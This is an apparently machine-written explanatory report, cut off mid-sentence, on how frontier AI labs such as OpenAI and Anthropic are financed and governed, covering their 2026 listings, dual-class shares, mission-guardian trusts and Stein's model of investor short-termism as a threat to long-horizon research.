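# The race to AGI and the survival of long-term research under investor pressure

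## The companies, their money and who controls them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A handful of companies, most of them American and some Chinese, are competing to build it first. There is no agreed test for AGI, so these companies can partly define for themselves what their investors are paying for. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) defines it much more loosely, as "a form of AI that surpasses humans at many tasks". On a generous reading, current models could be said to meet that definition already.

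A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable AI models of its time. A model is, roughly, a very large set of numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model does well on the data and tasks its makers give it. This takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The lab needs more chips to run earlier experiments and to answer customers' requests after training. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

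Compute costs far more than science funding can cover. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents compute from SpaceX under a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The US National Science Foundation, which funds basic research at universities, has a total budget of about $9 billion a year. The roughly $130 million that donors gave OpenAI while it was a pure nonprofit would pay for about three days of Anthropic's contract. Customers cover part of the bill, but OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were all still losing money in June 2026, according to ABC News, so the rest has to come from investors.

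### Where the money comes from, and what it buys

A lab starts with founders, who put in their work and keep most of the shares. Some labs also start with donors, who get no shares, no claim on later profits and no vote. OpenAI began in 2015 on donations. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and undo its conversion to a for-profit business. He lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late.

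The next source of money is the venture round, in which a company creates new shares and sells them to investment funds at a negotiated price. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) says that investors put $11 billion into OpenAI in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which buys a little under 1% of the company. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American fund Coatue led the round. Venture investors often also negotiate for a seat on the board, regular access to the accounts, or a right to get their money out ahead of other shareholders if someone buys the company. They usually can't sell their shares whenever they like. Most venture funds have promised to pay back their own backers within about ten years, so they need either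 a buyer for the whole company or a stock-market listing. This puts some pressure on a lab to produce results long before it lists.

Cloud and chip companies differ from other investors because they also supply the labs. They can profit both from their shares and from sales to the labs, which spend much of their money on chips and data centres. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI from 2019 on and reportedly had a claim to roughly 49% of its profits. The Decoder reported that after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the shares, then worth about $135 billion. Nvidia and Amazon joined Microsoft in OpenAI's $122 billion round of March 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven chip and cloud firms bought $26 billion of its stock alongside its listing, in a class of shares with almost no votes.

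Suppliers with few votes can still influence a lab, because labs sign long purchase commitments with them and owe the money whether or not the research works out. Deutscher, citing The Information, puts OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for private-company shares, lists a commitment by Anthropic of over $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business. These commitments may be a greater threat than any shareholder to a research director who wants compute for a ten-year project.

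The last step is an IPO (initial public offering), a company's first sale of shares to the public on a stock exchange. In the United States, the company must first file a registration document called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. An S-1 describes the company's business, risks, accounts, executive pay, planned use of the money raised and the rights attached to each class of share. It can also reveal information about other companies, as SpaceX's filing did with Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month. The SEC reviews the disclosures but does not judge whether the shares are a good investment. SpaceX had to state on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the SEC had neither approved nor disapproved the shares.

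Anthropic disclosed on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which it said gave it "the option to go public". It published the S-1 on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised $93.5 billion before fees. Buyers got shares they can sell on any trading day, a right to quarterly accounts, and a small share of the vote.

A listing appeals to OpenAI because public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", as its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press. But when OpenAI submitted its own draft in June, it said it might wait because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", which it didn't specify. By the end of September it had put off its listing and was looking for private money instead (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*). It now plans to list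 in 2027.

### Shares, votes and directors

A share gives its holder a claim on the company's money and, usually, a vote. Shareholders elect the directors, who form the board. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the biggest spending. The chief executive decides, within those limits, how much compute goes to research that may never make money. Whoever can choose most of the directors therefore has final, though indirect, control over that research.

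A shareholder's voting power can differ from their financial stake. With dual-class shares, a company issues two or more classes of stock with different numbers of votes per share. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 90, with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, a majority, while owning a tenth of the company. This is called founder control, which means that founders hold enough votes to decide shareholder matters, however much of the company they own.

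Companies usually say a dual-class share structure lets founders concentrate on the long term, while critics say it makes founders less accountable (Fortune, 2026). The structure has become common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

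In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, directors also owe legal duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Delaware courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and on good information, so a board that funds a ten-year research programme is in little legal danger. The pressure to cut such a programme comes mostly from shareholder votes, the share price and the need to raise more money.

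OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives Anthropic's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". (Morley teaches law at Yale, Berger and Simmerman are partners at a law firm, and all three advised Anthropic on the design.) Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value the stock lower because of its PBC status. But that status mainly permits directors to weigh interests other than shareholders' returns. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, and PBC status doesn't change who elects the board.

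Both companies have added a stronger protection, which this report calls mission guardians. These are people whom investors did not choose and who can override investors for the sake of the company's mission. OpenAI's guardian is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation had this power in October 2025 while owning 26% of the shares. Anthropic's guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose independent trustees elect a majority of the board.

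An investor kill switch is a rule that lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians or end their powers. The trust's original terms included one, a "failsafe" that, according to Morley and colleagues, let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

### What a long-horizon research bet looks like

A long-horizon research bet is expensive research that may take many years to produce results, if it ever does, and can't be shown to work in the meantime. DeepMind made one that succeeded. Demis Hassabis and two partners founded the lab in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. For years its best-known results were in games, first Atari and then Go. In 2016 it began trying to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and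 its parent company forgave £1.1 billion of its debt. In late 2020 its AlphaFold 2 system predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold is a slightly less clear example than it seems in hindsight, because an earlier version had already won an international prediction contest in 2018, which gave Google some sign that the work was going well. The reward was scientific, and whether Google recovers its money depends on drug development, which is slow.

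SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's frontier lab, in February 2026 with plans to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and there would be no local opposition. But every chip has to be launched by rocket, repairs are hard, and machines in a vacuum can shed heat only by radiating it away. A few test satellites would not show whether orbital data centres are profitable at scale, so shareholders will have to decide whether to fund them for years without that evidence.

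### The main developers in December 2026

Whether they can refuse depends on the company.

| Developer | Legal form | Main sources of money | Listed? | Who holds the deciding vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | Private investors, cloud and chip partners, customers | No, plans to list in 2027 | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | PBC | Customers, cloud and chip partners, public shareholders | Yes, since November 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust for most board seats, the seven co-founders for nearly everything else |
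| Google DeepMind | Division of Google, whose parent is Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Google's profits, mostly from advertising | Through Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders (2025) |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Its own profits, mostly from advertising | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg, its founder (2025) |
| SpaceX with xAI | Ordinary corporation (Texas) | Satellite internet, launches, compute rental, public shareholders | Yes, since June 2026 | Elon Musk |
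| Safe Superintelligence | Private company | Venture investors (2025) | No (2025) | Not public |
| DeepSeek | Private company (China) | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund (2025) | No (2025) | Liang Wenfeng, its founder (2025) |
| Moonshot | Private company (China) | Venture investors and Chinese technology groups, among them Alibaba (2025) | No (2025) | Not public |

The entries dated 2025 deserve some caution because the industry changes quickly and Safe Superintelligence, DeepSeek and Moonshot have published far less about their owners than the large American companies. Unlike the others, Safe Superintelligence is entirely a long-term bet. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with the declared plan of selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people.

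SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, had 85.1% of the votes before the company's listing, and only holders of the ten-vote shares, most of which he controls, can remove him as chief executive, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Anthropic's new shareholders have more reason to worry about the near term. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported an expectation that the company would ask them for patience in its first listed years while it burned through billions.

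### Four views

People who follow these companies disagree about how long investors will stay patient and whether their patience matters. Some expect investor pressure to squeeze out long-term research through short-termism, in which managers sacrifice long-run value to improve near-term results. Others think investors understand what they are buying and are paying for the long term. A third group wants founders or mission guardians to hold control so that shareholders cannot force a lab to drop slow or cautious work. A fourth thinks control of any one company matters little because no lab can hold back while its rivals press on. In this view, only pacing, a deliberate slowing of frontier AI across several companies at once, would change that.

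## The view that investor pressure will squeeze out long-term research

The best argument that investors will squeeze out long-term research is that even a sensible manager who answers to sensible investors will cut projects worth keeping. The argument starts from how investors value money they won't receive for years.

### What impatience does to a long bet

An investor who requires a return of 10% a year values $1.10 next year at $1 today. To value a more distant sum, the investor divides by 1.1 once for every year of waiting. Suppose a lab can spend $1 billion on a research bet with an even chance of paying $8 billion in eight years, and otherwise nothing. The average payoff is $4 billion, which is worth $1.87 billion today. Or the lab can spend the $1 billion on a product that returns $1.4 billion in one year. At a required return of 25%, the better choice changes:

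| Required return | Value today of the research bet | Value today of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.87 billion | $1.27 billion |
| 25% | $0.67 billion | $1.12 billion |

Raising the required return above about 16% reverses the ranking, even though the science is the same. Above about 19%, the research is worth less than it costs, so the lab should drop it even if it has money for both.

Research can lose to products even when investors are patient. If the lab could find an equally good product every year and reinvest the proceeds, its $1 billion would grow to almost $15 billion in eight years, far more than the research bet would pay if it succeeded. So a lab that moves compute from research to products isn't necessarily being short-sighted.

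### Stein's model

Surveys by Poterba and Summers (1995), cited in *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented*, found that companies set hurdle rates above their cost of capital. For example, a company might demand a 25% return from its projects when its investors ask for only 10%. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, the economist Jeremy Stein (1989) had already explained how such a gap could arise even if investors make no mistakes.

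In Stein's model, a company's earnings each year have a lasting part, which drifts up or down at random, and a one-off part, which is luck. Nobody can see the two parts separately, so when earnings rise by a dollar, investors raise their forecast for all later years by a fraction of a dollar, which Stein writes as α₀. The fraction is large if the lasting part changes quickly and small if changes in earnings are mostly luck.

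The manager can secretly raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by skipping an investment. Stein calls this borrowing. The first dollar borrowed costs little, because the manager gives up a project that would barely have earned the required return, but each further dollar costs more because it means giving up better projects.

The manager also owns shares and expects to sell a fraction of them, π, at this year's price. The same incentive arises if a takeover might force the manager to sell, if the manager's pay depends on the share price, or if the company needs to issue new stock. Borrowing a dollar brings in that dollar now and raises the share price. The cost comes next year, when the manager no longer holds all the shares. The manager keeps borrowing until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

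c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀ / r]

Here r is the return that investors require, b is the amount borrowed, and c′(b) is what the last borrowed dollar costs next year. The hurdle rate, the lowest return at which the manager will fund a project, is c′(b) − 1. If the manager expects to sell no shares (π = 0), the hurdle rate equals r. If instead the required return is 10%, the manager expects to sell 5% of their shares, and investors raise their forecast by 16 cents for each extra dollar of earnings, the hurdle rate is about 25%, and the manager turns down a project that would return 24%.

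Investors expect this, so they estimate how much a manager in this position will borrow and subtract it from the reported earnings, which keeps the share price from being too high. But a manager who stopped borrowing would look worse than an identical one who continued, because investors would still subtract the expected amount. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers didn't borrow and investors didn't subtract, but if investors stopped subtracting, a manager would gain by borrowing.

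The model covers only the trade-off between one year and the next. Applying its 25% rate to an eight-year project, as in the table, assumes that a lab uses the same hurdle rate for projects of every length.

Stein also gave reasons to expect less pressure on research and on young companies. Managers cut spending that outsiders can't see, but company accounts list research and development separately. This visibility probably protects a lab's total research budget more than its long-term research, because the lab can move a thousand chips from a ten-year project to next spring's model without changing the total.

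A young company's current earnings reveal little about its future, so α₀ is low and managers gain little by inflating those earnings. Stein quotes a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." By this logic, pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic should increase as they approach steady profits.

The squeeze on long-term research could come sooner if investors watch sales instead. *Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) models a company that can work either on increasing its sales or on earning more from each sale. If investors pay most attention to growth, a manager who cares about the share price will pursue it, and once investors know this, they have good reason to watch growth even more closely. A loss-making lab in this position would put its compute into whatever adds revenue soonest.

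A research unit with a rich parent company may not have to raise money, but Stein thought having a parent could also make things worse, because the unit's costs reduce earnings that investors follow closely. His example was Analog Devices, a chip company that invested in small technology firms. Until 1985 it could leave their profits and losses out of its income statement. After an accounting change forced it to include them, its new investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. But its in-house research kept growing, and this is only one company. DeepMind was less exposed to this pressure because its losses were small next to Google's profits.

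### Who can put pressure on an AI lab

A lab that has to raise money again next year is in much the same position as Stein's manager who has to sell shares. Investors often provide money in stages so that they can see results before paying more. Gad Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, studies company structures meant to put the public interest ahead of profit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, cite his point that venture investors can use staged financing to push a lab to give safety a lower priority. The same threat to withhold money would also work against slow research.

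Large partners can also provide their money in stages. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google had agreed to provide Anthropic with up to another $20 billion, subject to conditions. After Google bought about $10 billion of stock in the November share sale, $10 billion of that conditional money remained.

Partners that supply compute have more direct power over AI labs. Altman told an interviewer in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a Harvard Law Review article. Zinner reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November.

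Employees matter because they are hard to replace and own a lot of stock. *Amoral Drift* calls such people "superstakeholders", a term that also covers suppliers with shares. Unlike ordinary shareholders, who can sell if they are unhappy, superstakeholders can stop the company from working. In February 2024, OpenAI's employees could sell shares to the venture firm Thrive Capital at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. An engineer waiting for a sale like that has nearly the same incentive as Stein's manager. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, outside investors began to pull out of a planned purchase of employees' shares. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, and Altman was back within days.

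Founders have leverage for similar reasons. According to Fried and Reiter, Weiss argues that a valuable founder can prevent a company from focusing on safety. A founder who wants fast growth could also prevent a company from focusing on long-term research.

But founders can also use their leverage against investors, which counts against this view. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a law firm's guide to venture deals, describes sought-after AI founders who get investors to accept weaker protections. For example, investors may be able to veto a sale of the company only if the sale would return less than an agreed multiple of their money. Axios' *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders* (2025) reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI lab Thinking Machines, left for Meta soon after investors put $2 billion into the lab. Investors who can't keep a founder from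 leaving are unlikely to dictate the research agenda. Their influence probably comes mostly from the lab's need for its next funding round.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up their social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to make more money by polluting. Many shareholders may dislike the pollution, but each knows that their few shares won't decide the outcome, so they take the money. Boards that want to avoid a takeover start polluting before a bidder appears. Boards also tend to believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

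Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter shows how hard it can be for a board to refuse a high offer. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Musk's offer was so far above what advisers thought Twitter was worth that directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong owner.

Hart and Zingales suggested shifting power from shareholders to a board or a controlling owner, for instance through dual-class shares or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly this. *Amoral Drift* argues that they guarded against the wrong people, because superstakeholders want profit as much as shareholders do and have more power over the companies.

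This is a good argument about safety, but a weaker one about long-term research. Amoral drift is the displacement of a social mission by profit, whereas short-termism sacrifices larger profits later for profit now. *Amoral Drift* says that owning stock makes employees and suppliers favour riskier but potentially more profitable choices, and a long research bet with a huge payoff fits that description. They would mainly have reason to oppose such a bet if they wanted to sell their shares soon. Safety research that may never earn anything is in more danger, because selfish shareholders have little reason to support it, even if they are patient.

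The article's main proposal is to give employees more stock if the company meets safety goals and less if it doesn't. Companies usually measure such goals over about three years, but some harms from AI may take decades to appear, and few recruits would wait that long for their pay. Rewarding ten-year research this way would have the same problem.

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) that AI companies need so much money that investors can ask for control rights in return. He adds that protecting a board from investors isn't enough, because the board itself may abandon the mission. No contract can specify in advance which chief executive to hire or how to balance business against social needs, so someone outside the company needs both the power and a reason to hold the board to its promises. He also wants labs to disclose as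 much as public companies do. A stock-market listing achieves that, but it also makes managers worry about the daily share price.

Weiss is more sceptical and suggests these structures may be better understood as public relations. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the "real test" will come if public benefit becomes costly. Fried and Reiter say the standard critique is that mission guardians will give in to funders, founders and employees, but the two worry at least as much about guardians who do too much.

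### Why patient investors might not help

The best reply to this view is that a rational investor pays for expected value, however distant. At a required return of 10%, the research bet costs $1 billion and is worth $1.87 billion, so announcing it should add $0.87 billion to the company's value. The economist Michael Jensen, whom Stein was answering, argued that managers who cut good projects lower their own company's share price. He thought they would do so only if they owned little stock and had badly designed pay, or if they misunderstood what investors value. He cited a study that found share prices outside the oil industry tend to rise when companies announce more investment.

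Stein answered that this finding is compatible with short-termism. If managers fund only projects that clear a very high hurdle, any project they announce is likely to be excellent and the share price should rise, but the good projects they rejected are never announced.

People who hold this view also say that outsiders can't tell a good long bet from a bad one. Suppose that for every bet with a 50% chance of paying $8 billion, two others sound just as convincing but have only a 10% chance. At a 10% required return, the weaker bets are worth $0.37 billion each. An investor who can't tell the three apart values each at the average, $0.87 billion, which is less than the $1 billion it costs. A lab's share price then falls when it announces a good bet, even though investors are patient and have calculated correctly.

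Evidence of progress during a project can fix this, as AlphaFold's early contest win may have done for Google. If this view is right, investors are likely to tolerate long projects that produce such evidence, and the projects most at risk are those with nothing to show until the end.

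## The view that investors are paying for the long term

Building AGI is a long-term research bet, yet investors have funded it through years of losses. In 2025 OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In March 2026 investors gave it another $122 billion.

Some people think investors are paying for the long term. In their view, labs are selling investors a chance at AGI, so investors who made a lab drop its long-term research would destroy what they had paid for. The lab's ordinary products help fund the research and make the lab less dependent on any one backer.

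### The 2026 listings

The stock-market listings of 2026 tested whether the public would also pay for a chance at AGI. In June, Axios noted that three American companies could go public within the year at valuations above $1 trillion each, which no company had done on an American exchange. SpaceX went first and raised $75 billion that month. It held the record for the largest IPO until Anthropic broke it in November (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

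On 10 November, Anthropic told regulators that it hoped to raise about $61 billion in its IPO, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. The price range was $70 to $78 a share, according to Ingram (2026) in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*. Eight days later it set the price at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It also sold more shares than planned, about 980 million, and raised $81.3 billion. Extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy brought the total to $93.5 billion. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, so the company was worth about $1.75 trillion.

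The buyers knew they were getting little control, because the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An investor who wanted to force a company to make quick profits would be unlikely to choose this one. But an investor who planned to sell within a few months wouldn't care much about votes.

### What the price implies

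Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about $68 billion a year, so at a $1.5 trillion valuation investors paid about 22 times annualized revenue.

Suppose that revenue stopped growing and Anthropic managed to keep 20% of it as profit, or $13.6 billion a year. An investor who requires a 10% return would pay $136 billion for that income, even if it continued forever. That is 9% of the IPO price, so the other 91% is a payment for growth that hasn't happened yet.

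If Anthropic pays no dividends, the same investor needs the company to be worth $3.9 trillion in ten years. If by then it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, and investors value it at 25 times that profit, it will need revenue of about $620 billion a year, nine times the current level.

A high price shows that investors care about the future, but it's weak evidence that they care about the distant future, because the growth they're paying for doesn't have to take ten years. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, and at that pace it would reach $620 billion a year in about eighteen months. An investor might pay 22 times revenue because they believe in a decade of research, or because they expect two more years like the last one.

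In *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026), technology writer John Gruber argues that the IPO makes sense only to buyers who believe Anthropic is about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence, and he compares this to waiting for the rapture. He is mocking the idea, but he agrees with this view's supporters about what the company is selling. He probably overstates what the price requires. Walmart and Amazon each already have more than $620 billion in annual sales, so Anthropic could justify its price by becoming an extremely large company that still has rivals.

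### How revenue supports research

In *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026), the financial writer Byrne Hobart admits that he was slow to take Anthropic seriously as a business, since it had looked to him like a more cautious and less commercial OpenAI. In late 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". He reasoned that revenue makes money and a data centre costs it.

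Revenue now pays for a lot of Anthropic's work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, found from the company's filing that it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. The $10 billion difference is less than customers paid Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI* that Anthropic's revenue has overtaken its compute costs. A lab in this position can fund a slow project without asking investors for permission, at least until its bills for future compute come due.

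Customers also show a lab what its models fail at. A model with excellent test scores might still lose track of a week-long programming job, and paying customers will notice. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to customers' dislike of several versions of its Opus model, at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive. This feedback is useful, but customers can only complain about work they already give to AI, so they are a poor guide to research that won't lead to a product for ten years.

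Revenue only partly frees a lab from its backers, because it can replace their money more easily than their servers. More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 250 of them paid over $10 million, according to Rijo. Losing any one of these customers would hurt Anthropic less than losing a major investor. But Amazon and Google are both Anthropic's largest investors and its biggest business partners by revenue (PitchBook, 2026). OpenAI has a similar problem, since nearly half of its 2025 spending went to Microsoft.

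### Closing the loop

Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on automating AI research. It calls the last step "closing the loop", which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as the point when AI agents can build and train new models themselves. Each version of Claude could then improve the next, a process also known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic hasn't reached that point, but its engineers already delegate hours of work to agents and on average produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

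Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making this the core business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If he is right, Anthropic's shareholders can't easily complain that research distracts the company from its business.

Anthropic's claims in the filing became bolder as the listing approached. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a large acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it said that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, and on 10 November that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic based its decision on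 the models it expects to build, because it didn't think its current ones were enough to meet the threshold.

Sceptics cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) would point out that a prospectus is partly an advertisement. But there is outside evidence for the acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to Zinner's *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (2026), most of METR's staff on the project think Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, though they are less sure of the cause than of the speed-up itself. Anthropic keeps some of the forecasts behind its own decision secret, so outsiders still can't check them.

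Faster research would help long-term research bets survive impatient investors. In the earlier example, a required return of 25% made the eight-year research bet worth less than the one-year product. If AI cut the wait to four years, the bet would be worth $1.64 billion and the product $1.12 billion, so the lab should choose the research.

But AI won't shorten every project by the same amount. The S-1 also refers to "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*). Even if Claude designed a perfect Alzheimer's drug tomorrow, doctors would need years to test whether it slowed the disease.

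Investors might also fund the acceleration and get little of the benefit. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports a worry that more efficient research will push down the price of using AI. If the price of a task halves, a lab has to sell twice as many tasks to keep the same revenue. Safety concerns may also slow the acceleration. Anthropic told investors that it doesn't plan to let Claude design frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible.

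### Whether patience depends on growth

Investors have been patient mostly while revenue was growing extremely fast, so slower growth at Anthropic in autumn 2026 tested their patience. The company's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, then grew by less than half in the third. When the first third-quarter figures came out in late October, prediction markets' estimate of the company's value fell by only about 4%. Mowshowitz thinks this was because traders already knew that its models had lost ground. Three weeks later, investors paid more for the shares than Anthropic had asked.

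Expectations may have fallen before that. The *Anthropic IPO Preview* from AllMind, a company that builds on Anthropic's models, says traders in September gave about 60% odds of a first-day value of $2 trillion. Anthropic closed about $250 billion below that, on a day when worries about AI pushed the main American stock indexes to seven-month lows.

OpenAI's growth also slowed, and it had more trouble raising money. Its November round raised little more than a third of the $30 billion it had hoped for, at a reduced valuation. The new valuation of $1.25 trillion was still almost 50% higher than the $852 billion that NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* gave in June as its last private valuation. Investors seem to have responded to slower growth by offering less rather than by withdrawing.

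Anthropic's valuations have followed its revenue closely. In May its private valuation of $965 billion was about 20.5 times its annual revenue at the time, and at the IPO in November the multiple was about 22. Between those dates its valuation rose by 55% and its revenue by 44%. If investors were mostly buying a distant chance at AGI, it would be odd for the valuation to follow this year's revenue so closely.

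Supporters can reply that revenue is the best available evidence of which lab will reach AGI, much as an early contest win was evidence that AlphaFold would work. This is reasonable, but supporters who argue this concede a lot, because labs judged on revenue are still under the pressure to chase growth that Aghion and Stein described.

A better reply is that shareholders who lose patience can only sell their shares to someone else, and the company keeps the cash it raised. Anthropic could therefore survive a long slump in its share price if it didn't need to sell more shares. But it may well need to, because it has about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute.

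### Which long bets investors choose

Investors who are patient about AGI may be patient only about scaling, which means improving current methods by giving them more compute and data. Scaling may take many years to reach AGI, but investors get a new model, new test scores and new revenue figures every few months. A team trying to replace current methods might have nothing comparable to show for six years. So even investors who sincerely want AGI could underfund research that turns out to be necessary for it.

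Automating research could make this imbalance worse. METR found its speed-up on well-specified tasks, where it's easy to tell whether a change has helped. If AI doubles the productivity of that kind of research but barely changes that of exploratory work, a lab gives up more progress on well-specified research each time it assigns chips to exploratory work.

Supporters expect the opposite, because AI agents should make it cheap to try unfashionable ideas. They can also point to Safe Superintelligence, which is good evidence that some investors will fund a lab with nothing to sell. However, few researchers with a strange idea and no results have the reputation of the lab's co-founder, Ilya Sutskever.

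## The view that founders or mission guardians should hold control

A researcher with a strange idea and no results needs a backer whom investors can't remove. People who hold the third view want that backer to be a lab's founders or its mission guardians. They defend both arrangements in similar language about the long term, but founder control lets one or a few people act on their own judgement, whatever they decide, while guardians are there to protect a written purpose and may have to defend it against the founders too.

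### Google's case for founders

Larry Page made the classic case for founder control in Google's 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*. He wrote that outside pressure too often tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly market expectations. He compared a management team distracted by short-term targets to a dieter who steps on the scales every half hour. He said Google would instead take big risks, such as a project with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars.

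Buyers in Google's IPO got one vote per share, while many existing shareholders had ten. This left Larry Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, with 37.6% of the votes, and all executives and directors together with 61.4%. Page told investors they were placing a "potentially risky long term bet on the team". He admitted the strategy might be wrong, and that studies disagreed about whether dual-class shares hurt a company's share price.

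In 2004, Larry Page planned only three to five years ahead, usually expected projects to show some benefit within a year or two, and meant to spend the vast majority of Google's resources on its main businesses. A lab run this way could still close a team that had nothing to show after six years. Google also had enough cash at the time to fund itself. The founder of a loss-making AI lab, even one with most of the votes, still has to persuade shareholders to buy more stock.

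### How the votes work

If founders own a fraction f of a company and their shares carry k votes each, while everyone else's carry one, the founders' share of the votes is

kf / (kf + 1 − f)

For the earlier example of 10% of the shares with ten votes each, that is 52.6%. The founders keep their majority as long as f is greater than 1 / (k + 1), which for ten-vote shares is about 9.1%. That margin is thin for a company that keeps issuing stock:

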